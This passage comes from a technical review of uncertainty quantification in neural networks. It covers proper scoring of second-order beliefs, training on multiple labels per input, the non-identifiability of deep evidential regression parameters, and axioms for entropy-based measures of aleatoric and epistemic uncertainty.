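- (i) L(·, y) is almost continuous for every label y, and for all labels y and all reports Q and R, L(Q, y) < L(R, y) exactly when m_Q(y) > m_R(y).
- (ii) For some label y and some reports Q and R, L(R, y) < L(Q, y) although m_R(y) < m_Q(y), and Σ_{k≠y} [L(R, k) − L(R, y)] ≤ Σ_{k≠y} [L(Q, k) − L(Q, y)].

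Condition (i) covers losses that rank reports only by the mean probability they gave to the observed label. Condition (ii) covers losses that sometimes score a report better than another that gave that label a higher mean probability, as happens when a penalty favours flat distributions. The inequality at the end roughly requires that the loss not penalise errors on some classes much more than errors on others. Bengs and colleagues say that the two conditions don't cover every possible loss, so their results "do not completely exclude existence".

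The theorem as printed is too broad. With two classes, the squared error of the averaged prediction, L(R, y) = (1 − m_R(y))², meets condition (i) but is still proper, because it is an ordinary proper score applied to the mean. The proof needs a belief whose mean probability for one class, m, is below a bound that depends on the belief. For squared error this bound is m/2, and no positive m is below that. Condition (ii) has a similar problem with three classes, because squared error summed over the classes meets it and is also proper. Q with means 0.4, 0.6 and 0 and R with means 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32 show that it meets the condition when the first class is observed.

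Replacing "proper" with "strictly proper" repairs the theorem, and the argument from the mean then makes both conditions unnecessary. Losses that are proper but not strictly proper do not help, because under any of them a learner can replace its belief with another that has the same mean without increasing its expected loss. The inner log loss is an example.

Shen and colleagues object that the result covers only losses computed from sampled outcomes. One can instead train a network to minimise its KL divergence from a target second-order distribution built by other means, such as from the spread of an ensemble's predictions. This loss is lowest when the network's second-order distribution matches the target. The objection is fair for distillation, although the network then also learns any errors in the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

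They extend the objection to the standard evidential losses, which can also be written as KL divergences. This is less convincing because the target in those losses is a Dirichlet built from the one observed label. The loss is therefore still a function of a report and a single outcome, and the argument from the mean applies in full.

Bengs and colleagues attribute the failure to the loss, which compares a distribution over probabilities with a label rather than with a probability. A comparison with probabilities would require observing draws of the probabilities themselves, which they consider impossible even in principle because each input has only one true distribution. They conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and start from a prior.

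### Two tosses of the same coin

Another way to avoid the problem is to use several labels for the same input, which carry information about its probabilities that one label does not. Two tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability θ agree with probability θ² + (1 − θ)². Someone certain that the coin is fair therefore gives agreement a probability of 1/2, while someone with a uniform belief over θ gives it 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, because the coin is probably biased and a biased coin is more likely to give the same result twice.

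The log score can therefore reward honesty if it scores forecasts of both flips together. The uniform belief implies a probability of 1/3 for two heads, 1/3 for two tails and 1/6 for each mixed order, while certainty that the coin is fair implies 1/4 for each of the four outcomes.

| Actual belief | Reported belief | Expected log score, one toss | Expected log score, two tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
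| Uniform | Uniform | 0.693 | 1.330 |
| Uniform | Certainly fair | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| Certainly fair | Certainly fair | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| Certainly fair | Uniform | 0.693 | 1.445 |

With one toss, the expected loss is the same in all four rows. With two tosses, the honest report has the lower expected loss under each belief. Both tosses must come from the same coin, because tosses of two coins whose biases are drawn independently from the uniform distribution agree only half the time.

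The errors of a forecast show the same thing. If a network predicts p̂ where the true probability is p, the expected squared error on one label is p(1 − p) + (p − p̂)², the label's variance plus the square of the network's own mistake. With two independent labels for the same input, the expected product of the errors, (y₁ − p̂)(y₂ − p̂), is exactly (p − p̂)². The noise averages out because it is independent between the labels, while the mistake is common to both.

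### Training on pairs

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this into a training method. Their network learns from inputs with two independent labels each and predicts the pair jointly, using ordinary cross-entropy. For ten classes it needs a hundred outputs instead of ten. The title refers to a student who peeks at someone else's answer: if seeing one label improves the prediction of the other, the network did not already know the probabilities. They measure the improvement with

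V(y) = p̂(y) × [ p̂(y | y) − p̂(y) ]

where p̂(y | y) is the predicted probability that the second label is y given that the first one was. For the coin of unknown bias, V is 1/2 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/12, which is the variance of the uniform distribution. For the coin known to be fair, V is zero.

The guarantee depends on calibration. An ordinary forecast is calibrated if, for example, the outcome occurs for 70 percent of the inputs that receive a prediction of 70 percent. Johnson and colleagues call a predictor *second-order calibrated* if it also correctly reports how much the true probabilities vary among inputs that receive the same prediction. They prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs, so a calibrated pair predictor also provides the variance.

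It follows that V equals the average squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities. By Chebyshev's inequality, the gap exceeds √(V/β) for at most a fraction β of the inputs, though this doesn't bound the gap for any particular input. If the network predicts a 50 percent chance of heads for every coin in a batch and reports V = 0.0005 for each, at least 95 percent of the coins have a true probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6.

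A trained network may not be calibrated. For two classes, Johnson and colleagues also give a correction that works for any predictor and makes no assumptions about the true probabilities. It uses the products of errors described above, computed on a held-out set of pairs, to find a factor by which to widen the intervals. If the predictor is badly wrong, the intervals remain valid but may be too wide to use.

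In a synthetic test with plentiful data, they compared the method with others on a curve that was too wiggly in places for the models to fit. An ensemble and a Gaussian process (a standard Bayesian model of curves) gave wrong predictions in those places with high confidence. An evidential network reported high uncertainty in other places, where its fit was good. The variance from pairs followed the actual error. Ordinary Bayesian methods can therefore also be unreliable when the model's assumptions are wrong, even with abundant data.

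For long outputs such as sentences, they measure confidence by the ratio C(y) = p̂(y)/p̂(y | y), where p̂(y | y) is the probability of y after the model has seen y as the other answer. If the pair predictor is calibrated, the share of responses that the true process would never produce is at most 1 minus the average C. They trained a small language model on pairs of true statements about digits of π, with early digits appearing more often. When asked about digit 2,506, which it had not learned, the model gave "That's the number six" a probability of about 1 percent, and 3.3 percent after seeing the same sentence as the other answer, so C was 0.29. Across the test, the rate of false statements mostly stayed slightly below the bound. But C sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and it reached 10,000 or more for a few malformed sentences.

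Another of their experiments is closer to the deference problem. A network imitated experts crossing a grid that contained a frozen lake. The experts always knew which patch of ice was unsafe, but the network's input showed the patch only half the time. When the patch was hidden, plain imitation would have sent the network across the ice at random. The demonstrations in each training pair shared the same unsafe patch, so one expert's route over the ice gave information about the other's. Routes across the lake therefore had low confidence when the patch was hidden, and filtering them out left only the paths around the lake.

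A mentor could fix this kind of ignorance by looking at the lake, but more demonstrations of the same sort would not remove it. The result also depends on how the designers formed the pairs. If they had paired demonstrations from episodes with different unsafe patches, the experts' choices would have looked like noise.

### More than two labels

Pairs of labels determine only the mean and variance of the true probabilities within a group. Suppose half the coins in a bag have a bias of 0.211 and half have a bias of 0.789. This bag has the same mean and variance as one whose biases are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so pairs of tosses cannot distinguish the two bags. Four tosses of each coin can, because all four land the same way with probability 0.389 for the two-valued bag and 0.4 for the uniform one.

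Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, extend the method to any number of labels per input. In their example, a model gives a 50 percent chance that a bone in an X-ray needs a cast. The scans that receive this prediction might all be ambiguous, or half might be clear cases for a cast and half clear cases against. One label per scan cannot distinguish these two possibilities. With two independent labels per scan, every combination of labels is equally common for ambiguous scans, while the two labels always match for clear ones.

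A predictor is *higher-order calibrated* if the second-order distribution it outputs matches the actual spread of true probabilities among the inputs that receive that output. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that, for such a predictor, the aleatoric part of the usual entropy split equals the average true noise across those inputs, and the mutual information equals the average KL divergence of their true probabilities from the mean. The proof assumes nothing about how the data arise.

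To achieve this, they group inputs by the prediction of an ordinary classifier, collect k labels for each of a sample of inputs in each group, and use the label frequencies as the second-order distribution. The distance from full higher-order calibration is then at most K/(2√k), where K is the number of classes, plus any error in fitting the k-label data. For two classes and a distance of 0.1, this requires 100 labels per input. Two labels per input are enough if one measures noise by 4p(1 − p) instead of Shannon entropy, because this measure depends only on the mean and variance. With Shannon entropy, the number of labels needed grows with the required accuracy.

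The number of inputs needed also grows quickly with the number of classes and labels per input. By their formula, a tolerance of 0.1 with 95 percent confidence takes about 1,000 labelled pairs per group for two classes and about 8,000 for ten. Ten classes with ten labels per input take nearly 13 million inputs per group. These numbers are sufficient for the guarantee, but fewer may be enough in practice. In a test on photographs labelled by many people, their estimates of noise improved with more labels per input.

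In both papers, epistemic uncertainty means variation among inputs that the network treats alike. A model that gives every X-ray the same prediction can be perfectly calibrated in this sense, with a large and correct estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The estimate falls as the model learns to tell the scans apart. Evidential losses fail to produce this decrease. But the guarantees hold only on average over inputs from the same source as the calibration data, and Ahdritz and colleagues list out-of-distribution detection as an open problem.

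Repeated labels are also not always available. Several doctors can read the same scan, and a large model can label the same input many times to train a smaller one, but a patient's illness has only one outcome. Asking several doctors to predict that outcome is at best a partial substitute, because doctors who share a blind spot will agree on a wrong answer, and a network trained on their labels will produce low estimates of both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

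## Why the data cannot fix the parameters of deep evidential regression

Deep evidential regression trains on one measured value per input, so it has the same problem as classification with single labels. Simple algebra shows that the data can determine only three of the four numbers the network outputs for each input. The fourth sets how much of the uncertainty counts as noise and how much as ignorance.

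### The four outputs and the loss

In the model of Amini and colleagues, the four outputs γ, ν, α and β define a normal-inverse-gamma belief about the unknown mean μ and variance σ² of a measured value y:

- σ² ~ inverse-gamma(α, β)
- μ given σ² ~ normal(γ, σ²/ν)
- y given μ and σ² ~ normal(μ, σ²)

The inverse-gamma is a distribution over positive numbers, and its mean is β/(α − 1) when α is above 1. This mean is the aleatoric part, and dividing it by ν gives the epistemic part, β/((α − 1)ν).

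Averaging over all values of μ and σ² gives a Student-t distribution for y, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. Its centre is γ, its squared width is β(1 + ν)/(να), and it has 2α degrees of freedom (with more, it is closer to a normal distribution). The first term of the training loss is minus the logarithm of this density at the observed value. This is an inner loss because the averaging comes before the scoring.

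The second term penalises evidence in proportion to the error:

λ × |y − γ| × (2ν + α)

Amini and colleagues could not copy the penalty from classification, because the KL divergence from a normal-inverse-gamma belief with zero evidence is undefined. They tried a reference belief with very little evidence, but the results depended too heavily on the amount they chose. They report that, with the error-weighted penalty, setting λ to zero makes the network overconfident and setting it too high inflates the uncertainty.

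### Three numbers fitted, four reported

For a given σ², the gap between y and γ is the sum of two independent normal errors. One is the error in the mean, with variance σ²/ν, and the other is the noise, with variance σ². The data show only the sum, whose variance is σ²(1 + 1/ν). Multiplying an inverse-gamma variable by a constant multiplies β by the same constant, so the likelihood depends on β and ν only through

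c = β(1 + ν)/ν

Any positive ν therefore fits equally well if β = cν/(1 + ν). With α = 2 and c = 2, for example:

| ν | β | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total | Penalty factor 2ν + α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.82 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 | 0.18 | 2 | 22 |

All three rows give the same probability to every possible measurement, so no amount of data can distinguish them. The network learns the total variance, c/(α − 1), but its split into epistemic and aleatoric parts is arbitrary. An agent that asks its mentor when the epistemic variance exceeds 1.5 would ask only in the first row, while one that uses the total variance would treat all three rows alike. This is one reason why this criticism may not apply to a rule based on the total.

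Meinert and Lavin (2021), in *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression*, compare the problem to recovering the variances of two normal variables from observations of their sum. In *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), particle physicists who use the method acknowledge the same degeneracy. Jürgens and colleagues prove in general (Theorem 3.2) that different sets of outputs give the same predictive distribution, so the loss without a penalty has no unique minimiser.

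The theorem of Jürgens and colleagues also covers networks that predict counts, using a gamma distribution over the rate of a Poisson process. Each gamma distribution gives a different predictive distribution, so the data do determine the parameters. Jürgens and colleagues still consider the epistemic estimate arbitrary, because the gamma distribution that best fits the scatter of the counts need not resemble the spread of rates that retraining the network would produce. A meaningful split therefore requires more than removing the degeneracy.

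In the original benchmark, Amini and colleagues' network had the best likelihood on unseen data, or was statistically tied for the best, on nine standard datasets. But because of the degeneracy, every row of the table has the same likelihood, so these scores are evidence for the predictive distribution, not for the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

### What the penalty does to ν

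The penalty distinguishes between the rows, but for a reason unrelated to the data. Its factor is smallest in the first row and keeps falling as ν shrinks. Since the likelihood does not change along the way, a smaller ν lowers the loss whenever the error is nonzero. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin show that the full loss therefore pushes ν toward zero whatever the data are. In that limit, the total uncertainty is entirely epistemic. Larger errors and a larger λ strengthen this push.

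Meinert and Lavin also found that the penalty uses the wrong formula for total evidence. In Bayesian updating, each real measurement adds 1 to ν and 1/2 to α, so the natural total is ν + 2α, but Amini and colleagues use 2ν + α. Correcting the formula does not help with the degeneracy, because the penalty still falls as ν shrinks.

An entropy penalty, which Jürgens and colleagues used in their own regression experiments, does have an optimum at a positive ν. But the data do not influence where it is. If c and α stay fixed, the part of the belief's entropy that varies with ν is

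log ν − (3/2) log(1 + ν)

This is largest at ν = 2, so at the optimum the epistemic part is exactly one third of the total for every input, every dataset and every positive λ. The fraction also depends on the convention used to describe the unknown noise. Using the standard deviation σ instead of the variance σ² changes the entropy and moves the optimum to ν = 1, which makes the epistemic part half of the total.

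### What trained networks report

Training usually stops well short of these optima, so a real network's outputs depend on the path that training took. To study this, Meinert and colleagues repeated an experiment from the original paper. They generated 1,000 points from the curve y = x³ for x between −4 and 4, added normal noise with standard deviation 3, and trained 50 small networks from different random starts.

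As in the results that had made the method attractive, the networks' epistemic estimate was high outside the range of the data and low inside it. But the aleatoric estimate, which should have been 3 everywhere, peaked at about 0.7. The width of the Student-t distribution, which the data do determine, was close to 3. α settled near 2, so these figures imply that ν was about 0.03 at the peak. By the method's formulas, about 97 percent of the variance there is epistemic, although nearly all of it is actually noise, since a thousand points leave little doubt about such a simple curve.

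Jürgens and colleagues used the same curve with 100, 500 and 1,000 points and compared the networks with a reference distribution from 100 resampled datasets. The evidential networks predicted the mean about as well as the reference model, but their epistemic uncertainty did not match the spread of the reference distribution, and adding the entropy penalty did not correct the mismatch. They also trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 points, changing only the random starting weights. Without a penalty, results from the inner loss varied widely between runs, as expected if the loss leaves a parameter free.

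### Why the ranking is often useful

The loss pushes ν toward zero everywhere, yet the epistemic estimate is higher in some places than in others. Meinert and colleagues attribute this to how fast ν falls during training. The penalty pushes ν down in proportion to the current error, so ν falls fastest where the network is most wrong. Early in training the likelihood also pushes ν down, because a poor fit calls for a wider distribution and lowering ν widens it. Once the width is about right, ν can fall further only if β changes with it, and by then the errors are small and the push is weak. In practice ν nearly stops falling, at a level determined mostly by the errors in the first few passes through the data.

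The epistemic estimate therefore reflects how hard each region was to fit at the start of training. This often correlates with ignorance, because regions with little data tend to take longer to learn, but a region can be hard to fit for other reasons. In the cubic example, an untrained network that outputs values near zero is wrong by up to 64 at the ends of the range and by almost nothing in the middle. This alone could make ν lowest at the ends, and a network that extrapolated the trend would report high uncertainty beyond them. A curve with its largest values in the middle would be a harder test.

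The explanation also means that the method works only because the optimiser fails to minimise the loss. When Meinert and colleagues added a similar penalty to other likelihoods, in which ν did not affect the width, ν quickly fell to zero within machine precision and the ranking disappeared.

Differences in noise can also distort the ranking, because noisy measurements produce large errors too. Meinert and colleagues showed this by training networks on a flat line with one very narrow pulse at its centre. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 to the left of the pulse and 0.1 to the right. The networks could not fit the pulse, so the epistemic estimate should have been high there and equal on both sides. With the original penalty, the estimate was lopsided because it included some of the noise on the right. Dividing the error in the penalty by the width of the Student-t distribution made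 the estimate roughly symmetric, though it varied between runs.

### Two replacement measures

Meinert and colleagues suggest reading the outputs differently. For aleatoric uncertainty, they use the width of the Student-t distribution,

w = √(β(1 + ν)/(αν))

and for epistemic uncertainty they use 1/√ν, the ratio of the two original standard deviations. The first is an improvement where the network fits well, since the data determine w and it came out near the true noise level on the cubic curve. The second still depends on ν, so it still depends on the course of training.

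They tested both measures on estimating distance from single photographs, using a network trained on more than 27,000 indoor images. They discarded the most uncertain pixels and checked whether the error on the rest fell. The original epistemic measure did well and 1/√ν was less helpful, but the original measure was nearly the same as w. The epistemic part equals c/((α − 1)(1 + ν)), which is almost the entire total when ν is close to zero, so the original measure was mostly measuring total uncertainty.

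An ordinary network that outputs only a mean and a variance gave a similar result. After 26,000 training steps its standard deviation was a well-calibrated estimate of its errors. After 45,000 steps it was less well calibrated but better at separating indoor scenes from unfamiliar images. Meinert and colleagues suspect that the estimated width is much larger than the real noise wherever the model is badly wrong, and so works as a proxy for ignorance if the noise is small. They present this as speculation because the dataset is so complex.

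### Tying the parameters together

The simplest way to remove the degeneracy is to give the network only three free outputs, which Meinert and Lavin do by fixing the ratio of ν to the degrees of freedom, 2α, for all inputs. They argue that evidence about the mean and evidence about the variance come from the same measurements, so ν and 2α should rise together. The likelihood then determines all three outputs, and the loss needs no penalty. In the example above, where α = 2 and the total is 2, a ratio of 1 gives ν = 4 and an epistemic part of 0.4, while a ratio of 1/2 gives ν = 2 and an epistemic part of 0.67. Meinert and Lavin acknowledge that the designer still chooses the overall scale, and they recommend rescaling the estimates afterwards if the scale matters.

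They also extended the method to several outputs, so that a network can learn how the errors in different outputs are correlated. In their test, 100 networks learned the two coordinates of points around a noisy circle from 300 examples, which were dense on one side and sparse on the other. With the ratio set to 1, a single parameter, ν, both acted as the evidence and controlled the tails. ν fell significantly where the data were sparse, as it should, but not in every network. It also depended strongly on the sample size. With fewer points the networks overfitted, and with more points ν soon rose to high values all around the circle.

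Unlike the usual evidential losses, this one produces more evidence with more data, but the evidence comes from the shape of the tails. Sparse data are easier to fit with a heavy-tailed curve, which has a low ν, while dense normal data make the true, lighter-tailed shape clear. If the noise had heavy tails, as with a sensor that occasionally gives wild readings, ν would stay low however much training data there was, and the noise would look like epistemic uncertainty. Tails are also hard to measure. When Meinert and Lavin fitted Student-t distributions directly to simulated data, the estimates were biased for small samples.

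*ELECTRIC* (2026), a method for reconstructing CT scans, gets a similar constraint in a different way. Its network can predict a number of observations, their mean and their scatter, and Bayes' rule combines these with a fixed prior to give the four parameters. The number of observations raises ν and α together, so the network no longer outputs them independently.

### Adding a prior or another measurement

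One could keep all four parameters and use a KL penalty that pulls them toward a complete prior belief. *Theoretical Study on the Evidential Learning-based Variational Autoencoder* (Wang, 2026) analyses this for a model with the same four-parameter structure in its internal layer. The penalty selects a unique ν for each fit, but that ν depends on the prior in a way that cannot be tested against data. Suppose the fitted γ, α and c equal the prior's. The optimum is ν = 1 if the prior is the second row of the table above and ν = 10 if it is the third, although the two priors make identical predictions about every measurement. For other fits, switching between such priors can even change which of two inputs has the larger epistemic share.

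A different repair supplies the missing information by measuring the noise separately. Wang (2026), in *PEEL*, first trains a CT reconstruction network on the Student-t likelihood alone, which gives γ, α and c, and then freezes it. The next step simulates 32 scans of each training object with fresh noise, runs them through the frozen network and records how much its output varies. An added part of the network learns to predict this variance, u, from a single scan. The remaining parameters follow directly:

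β = (α − 1)u and ν = u/(total − u)

For example, if the total is 2 and the measured noise variance is 1.82, ν is 10. On 30 new simulated objects at five radiation doses, the predicted noise variance had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.95 with the variance over 400 repeated scans. The predicted variance was below the total in about 99 percent of pixels, as the formula for ν requires. Wang ran the experiment once, on small synthetic images, and had no ground truth for the epistemic part.

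This removes the degeneracy, but the variance of the network's output is not always the right measure of noise. Suppose that the true brightness of a pixel varies between objects with variance 1, and the scan adds noise of variance 1, both normal. The best possible reconstruction is the average brightness plus half of the measured deviation from it, and its error has variance 0.5, all of it irreducible for a given scan. A network that produces this reconstruction halves the noise, so its output varies across repeated scans of one object with a variance of only 0.25. The method would label the other 0.25 epistemic, even though more training could not reduce it.

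(Some repairs address other faults. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024), for instance, adds a term to the loss to prevent the regression counterpart of the learning freeze in classifiers.)

### The defence of the method as a heuristic

Meinert and colleagues advise treating the method as a heuristic and validating it carefully for each application, rather than abandoning it. They argue that if high uncertainty only leads to rejecting the network's decision and falling back on human supervision, the exact value matters less, and a method that needs no out-of-distribution examples for training is still highly valuable.

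This is a good argument when a mentor has a fixed amount of time and can review the most uncertain 5 percent of cases. A reasonable ranking is then enough, provided that differences in noise do not dominate it, but an agent that weighs whether each question is worth asking needs more than a ranking.

In the recent paper *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis cite the heuristic argument to defend using evidential learning for search results. Their problem has an ambiguity of its own, because clicks reveal only the product of the probability that the user looks at a position and the probability that the result appeals to them. They simulated clicks with known probabilities on two search datasets and trained each model 15 times. With their best training procedure, the learned distributions for the positions were concentrated around the true values and mostly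 overlapped between runs. The model also predicted unseen clicks better than one that learned only point estimates.

This is encouraging for the predictions but is weaker evidence about the uncertainty. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis judged the distributions for the positions by eye because no standard test for epistemic uncertainty exists. A distribution can be centred on the right value and still be far too wide or too narrow for the amount of data behind it.

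Other papers still treat the outputs as valid measures of uncertainty. *Probabilistic Dating of Historical Manuscripts via Evidential Deep Regression* (2026) uses the original loss to date pages from their handwriting. It interprets the aleatoric part as the irreducible ambiguity of the script and ν as accumulated evidence. It also gives β/(ν(α − 1)) as the total variance, but this is only the epistemic part. The total is 1 + ν times as large, so in the third row of the table the formula would give 0.18 instead of 2.

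## Axioms that entropy and mutual information violate

Even if training produces a second-order distribution that exactly matches the belief the data justify, that belief still has to be converted into an amount of noise and an amount of ignorance. The usual formulas measure noise by the average entropy of the candidate predictions and ignorance by the mutual information. Wimmer and colleagues listed properties that any such measure should have and argued that these formulas lack several of them. The criticism also applies to Bayesian networks and ensembles, which use the same formulas as evidential networks.

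### Six properties and their motives

The axioms concern measures of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty that depend only on the second-order distribution.

- A0: None of the measures is ever negative.
- A1: Epistemic uncertainty is zero for a point mass, because someone certain of the true probabilities has nothing left to learn about them.
- A2: Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest for the uniform belief. By an old convention, a flat distribution represents complete ignorance.
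- A3: Spreading a belief out around the same mean never lowers epistemic or total uncertainty (weak version) or always raises them (strict version). A more dispersed belief leaves more open.
- A4: Moving a belief toward the centre, where all outcomes are equally likely, never lowers aleatoric or total uncertainty (weak) or always raises them (strict). Outcomes are hardest to predict at the centre.
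- A5: Moving a belief without changing its shape leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) gives the reason: epistemic uncertainty is about how spread out a belief is, wherever it lies.

Wimmer and colleagues' first four propositions are about A2, A3 and A5, and their fifth is about adding the parts up. Their examples use a coin with unknown probability θ of heads. In bits, the standard formulas give:

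| Belief about θ | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Half on θ = 0, half on θ = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uniform on [0.3, 0.7] | 1 | 0.961 | 0.039 |
| Uniform on [0.45, 0.85] | 0.934 | 0.891 | 0.043 |

### Conflict and ignorance

Total entropy depends only on the mean of the belief, so spreading the belief around its mean never changes the total. This violates the strict version of A3 (Proposition 1). The second row of the table describes someone who knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails. Wimmer and colleagues find it odd that this person has the same total uncertainty as someone who knows nothing about the coin. They also grant that uncertainty about the outcome can be seen as equal in the two cases. This seems right, since neither person can do better than even odds on the next flip. If total uncertainty means uncertainty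 about the outcome, strict A3 is a poor requirement for it.

Proposition 2, that mutual information violates A2, is more troubling. A uniform belief about the coin's bias scores 0.28 bits. A belief split evenly between "always heads" and "always tails" scores 1 bit, the maximum, even though it rules out every other bias.

This is because mutual information is the average KL divergence of the candidate predictions from their mean, and in the even bet both candidates are as far from the mean as they can be. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. The number of hypotheses hardly matters, since a belief split equally over the eleven biases 0, 0.1, ..., 1 scores 0.36 bits, about a third of the score for two hypotheses that contradict each other.

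Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the older Hartley measure, which is the logarithm of the number of remaining possibilities and ignores how far apart they are. It gives 3.46 bits for eleven candidate biases and 1 bit for two. Shaker and Hüllermeier also explain that mutual information seemed a natural choice because several plausible hypotheses that lead to quite different predictions can be a sign of ignorance.

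### An error in the proofs and a clash between the axioms

According to Proposition 4, mutual information also violates A3. Wimmer and colleagues' example moves from a belief that gives biases of 0.45 and 0.95 equal probability to the uniform belief. The mean falls from 0.7 to 0.5, so this is not a spread around the same mean. Mutual information also rises, from 0.24 to 0.28 bits, as A3 would require.

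Mutual information satisfies even the strict version of A3. Spreading the distribution out around the same mean leaves the total entropy unchanged. It lowers the aleatoric part, which is the average entropy, by Jensen's inequality, because entropy is strictly concave. Mutual information is the total minus the aleatoric part, so it rises. Sale, Bengs and colleagues (2023) repeat the mistaken claim in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*.

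The strict version of A3 also contradicts A2. If each bias θ in the uniform belief becomes 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise, the result is a belief that the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The average replacement for θ is θ itself, so this change spreads the belief without moving its mean. Strict A3 then requires the new belief to score higher than the uniform belief, but A2 requires the uniform belief to score highest. Every measure, not just mutual information, must therefore violate at least one of the two axioms.

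With the weak version, A2 and A3 are compatible only if the bet and the uniform belief tie for the maximum. A tie goes against the intuition behind A2, that the bet represents much more knowledge than the uniform belief. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, use the same bet to show that the field disagrees about whether epistemic uncertainty is maximal or minimal for it. They read the axioms as implying a value close to zero, since only two models are left, but the axioms as written imply that the value is maximal.

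### Whether a uniform belief is ignorance

A2 could be the axiom to drop. Sale and Hüllermeier, who helped propose it, dropped it within a year. In the version by Sale and colleagues, epistemic uncertainty is highest at the even bet on certain outcomes, and the uniform belief maximizes only total uncertainty. The 2024 paper on label-wise measures then restores the original A2. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) checks three epistemic measures against the axioms and finds that all three violate A2.

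There are good reasons to doubt that a uniform belief represents ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias θ also knows nothing about θ², the probability of two heads in a row. But a uniform belief over θ is not uniform over θ², because it gives a probability of one half to θ² being below 0.25.

The problem gets worse with more classes. For ten classes, the uniform belief over all sets of class probabilities gives only a 2 percent chance that any class has a probability above one half. Someone shown an unfamiliar photograph has no grounds for being 98 percent sure that it has no clear label. Mutual information for this belief is 0.54 bits out of a possible 3.32, and for a thousand classes it is 0.61 out of 9.97. These low scores are reasonable if one actually holds this belief, because it amounts to near certainty that the outcome is very noisy.

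Wimmer and colleagues partly agree. They note that critics of the uniform distribution object that it cannot distinguish knowing nothing from knowing that all outcomes are equally likely, and they wonder whether ordinary probability is the right tool for representing ignorance. Shaker and Hüllermeier discuss the main alternative, in which the learner keeps a set of distributions without weighting them. If the uniform belief does not represent ignorance, its low score is no evidence that mutual information measures ignorance badly, and the objection applies only to the second-order distribution.

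### Mutual information as regret

Mutual information can also be defended without intuitions about ignorance. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, start from regret, which is the expected loss of the learner's prediction minus the expected loss of the best prediction possible with the true probabilities. The learner cannot compute its regret without those probabilities, but it can average the regret over its own belief about them.

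Under log loss, the best prediction for the learner is the mean of its belief, m. If the true probabilities are θ and the outcome is y, the learner loses −log m_y and an informed forecaster loses −log θ_y. The expected difference is

E_θ [ Σ_y θ_y log(θ_y/m_y) ]

The sum is the KL divergence of θ from m, and its average over the belief is exactly the mutual information.

With a uniform belief about the coin's bias, the learner predicts 0.5 and has an expected loss of 1 bit. Knowing the bias would lower the expected loss to 0.72 bits, a reduction of 0.28 bits. In the even bet, knowing the bias would lower it from 1 bit to 0. Franc and Paplham prove that expected regret is the optimal criterion for deciding when to abstain, and they conclude that the axioms may not fit that task.

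The regret interpretation also helps to judge A5. Wimmer and colleagues illustrate its violation (Proposition 3) with the last two rows of the table above, for which they report epistemic values of 0.04 and 0.08 bits. The formula gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits, so mutual information still violates A5, but by much less in this example than they report. The violation is larger near the edges, where a uniform belief on [0.6, 1] scores 0.068 bits.

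This dependence on location makes sense under log loss. Consider a machine whose probability of failure is somewhere between 0 and 0.1, and a coin whose bias is somewhere between 0.45 and 0.55. The two intervals are equally wide, but mutual information is about six times as high for the machine (0.015 against 0.0024 bits). Whether a machine fails once in ten runs or once in a thousand usually matters far more than whether a coin lands heads 46 or 54 percent of the time. With other losses, location matters in other ways. Franc and Paplham derive the regret for squared loss and for the 0/1 loss, which counts wrong guesses, and their formulas give these values for the coin:

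| Belief about θ | Log loss (bits) | Squared loss | 0/1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 0.279 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| Half on 0, half on 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Uniform on [0.3, 0.7] | 0.039 | 0.013 | 0.1 |
| Uniform on [0.45, 0.85] | 0.043 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Under squared loss, the regret is the variance of θ, which satisfies A5. Under 0/1 loss, the regret for the last belief is almost zero, because "heads" is the right guess for nearly every bias in the interval. So A5 is reasonable for someone who cares about squared error, but not for someone who only has to guess heads or tails. The regret is highest for the even bet under all three losses.

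Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) generalise this point in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They define uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects from the best available action, so people who face different decisions may need different measures. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, likewise derive the entropy-based measures and many others from a choice of loss. They argue that uncertainty measures need no axioms of their own, and that disagreements between measures only reflect different losses.

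### What the regret interpretation leaves out

The learner computes its expected regret from its own belief, so the expected regret can be far from the actual regret. Under the uniform belief, the expected regret is 0.28 bits. The actual regret from announcing 0.5 is zero if the coin is fair and 1 bit if it has two heads.

Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore describe mutual information as a sometimes poor estimator of how far the entropy of the prediction will eventually fall as data accumulate. They tested this with exact Bayesian inference on coin flips and on normally distributed data, so the errors did not come from approximations. Mutual information came closer to the amount that the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters, which may explain why it works well for choosing which examples to label next. In their comparison, it worked better than total entropy for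 that task, although total entropy was the better estimate of the long-run fall in entropy.

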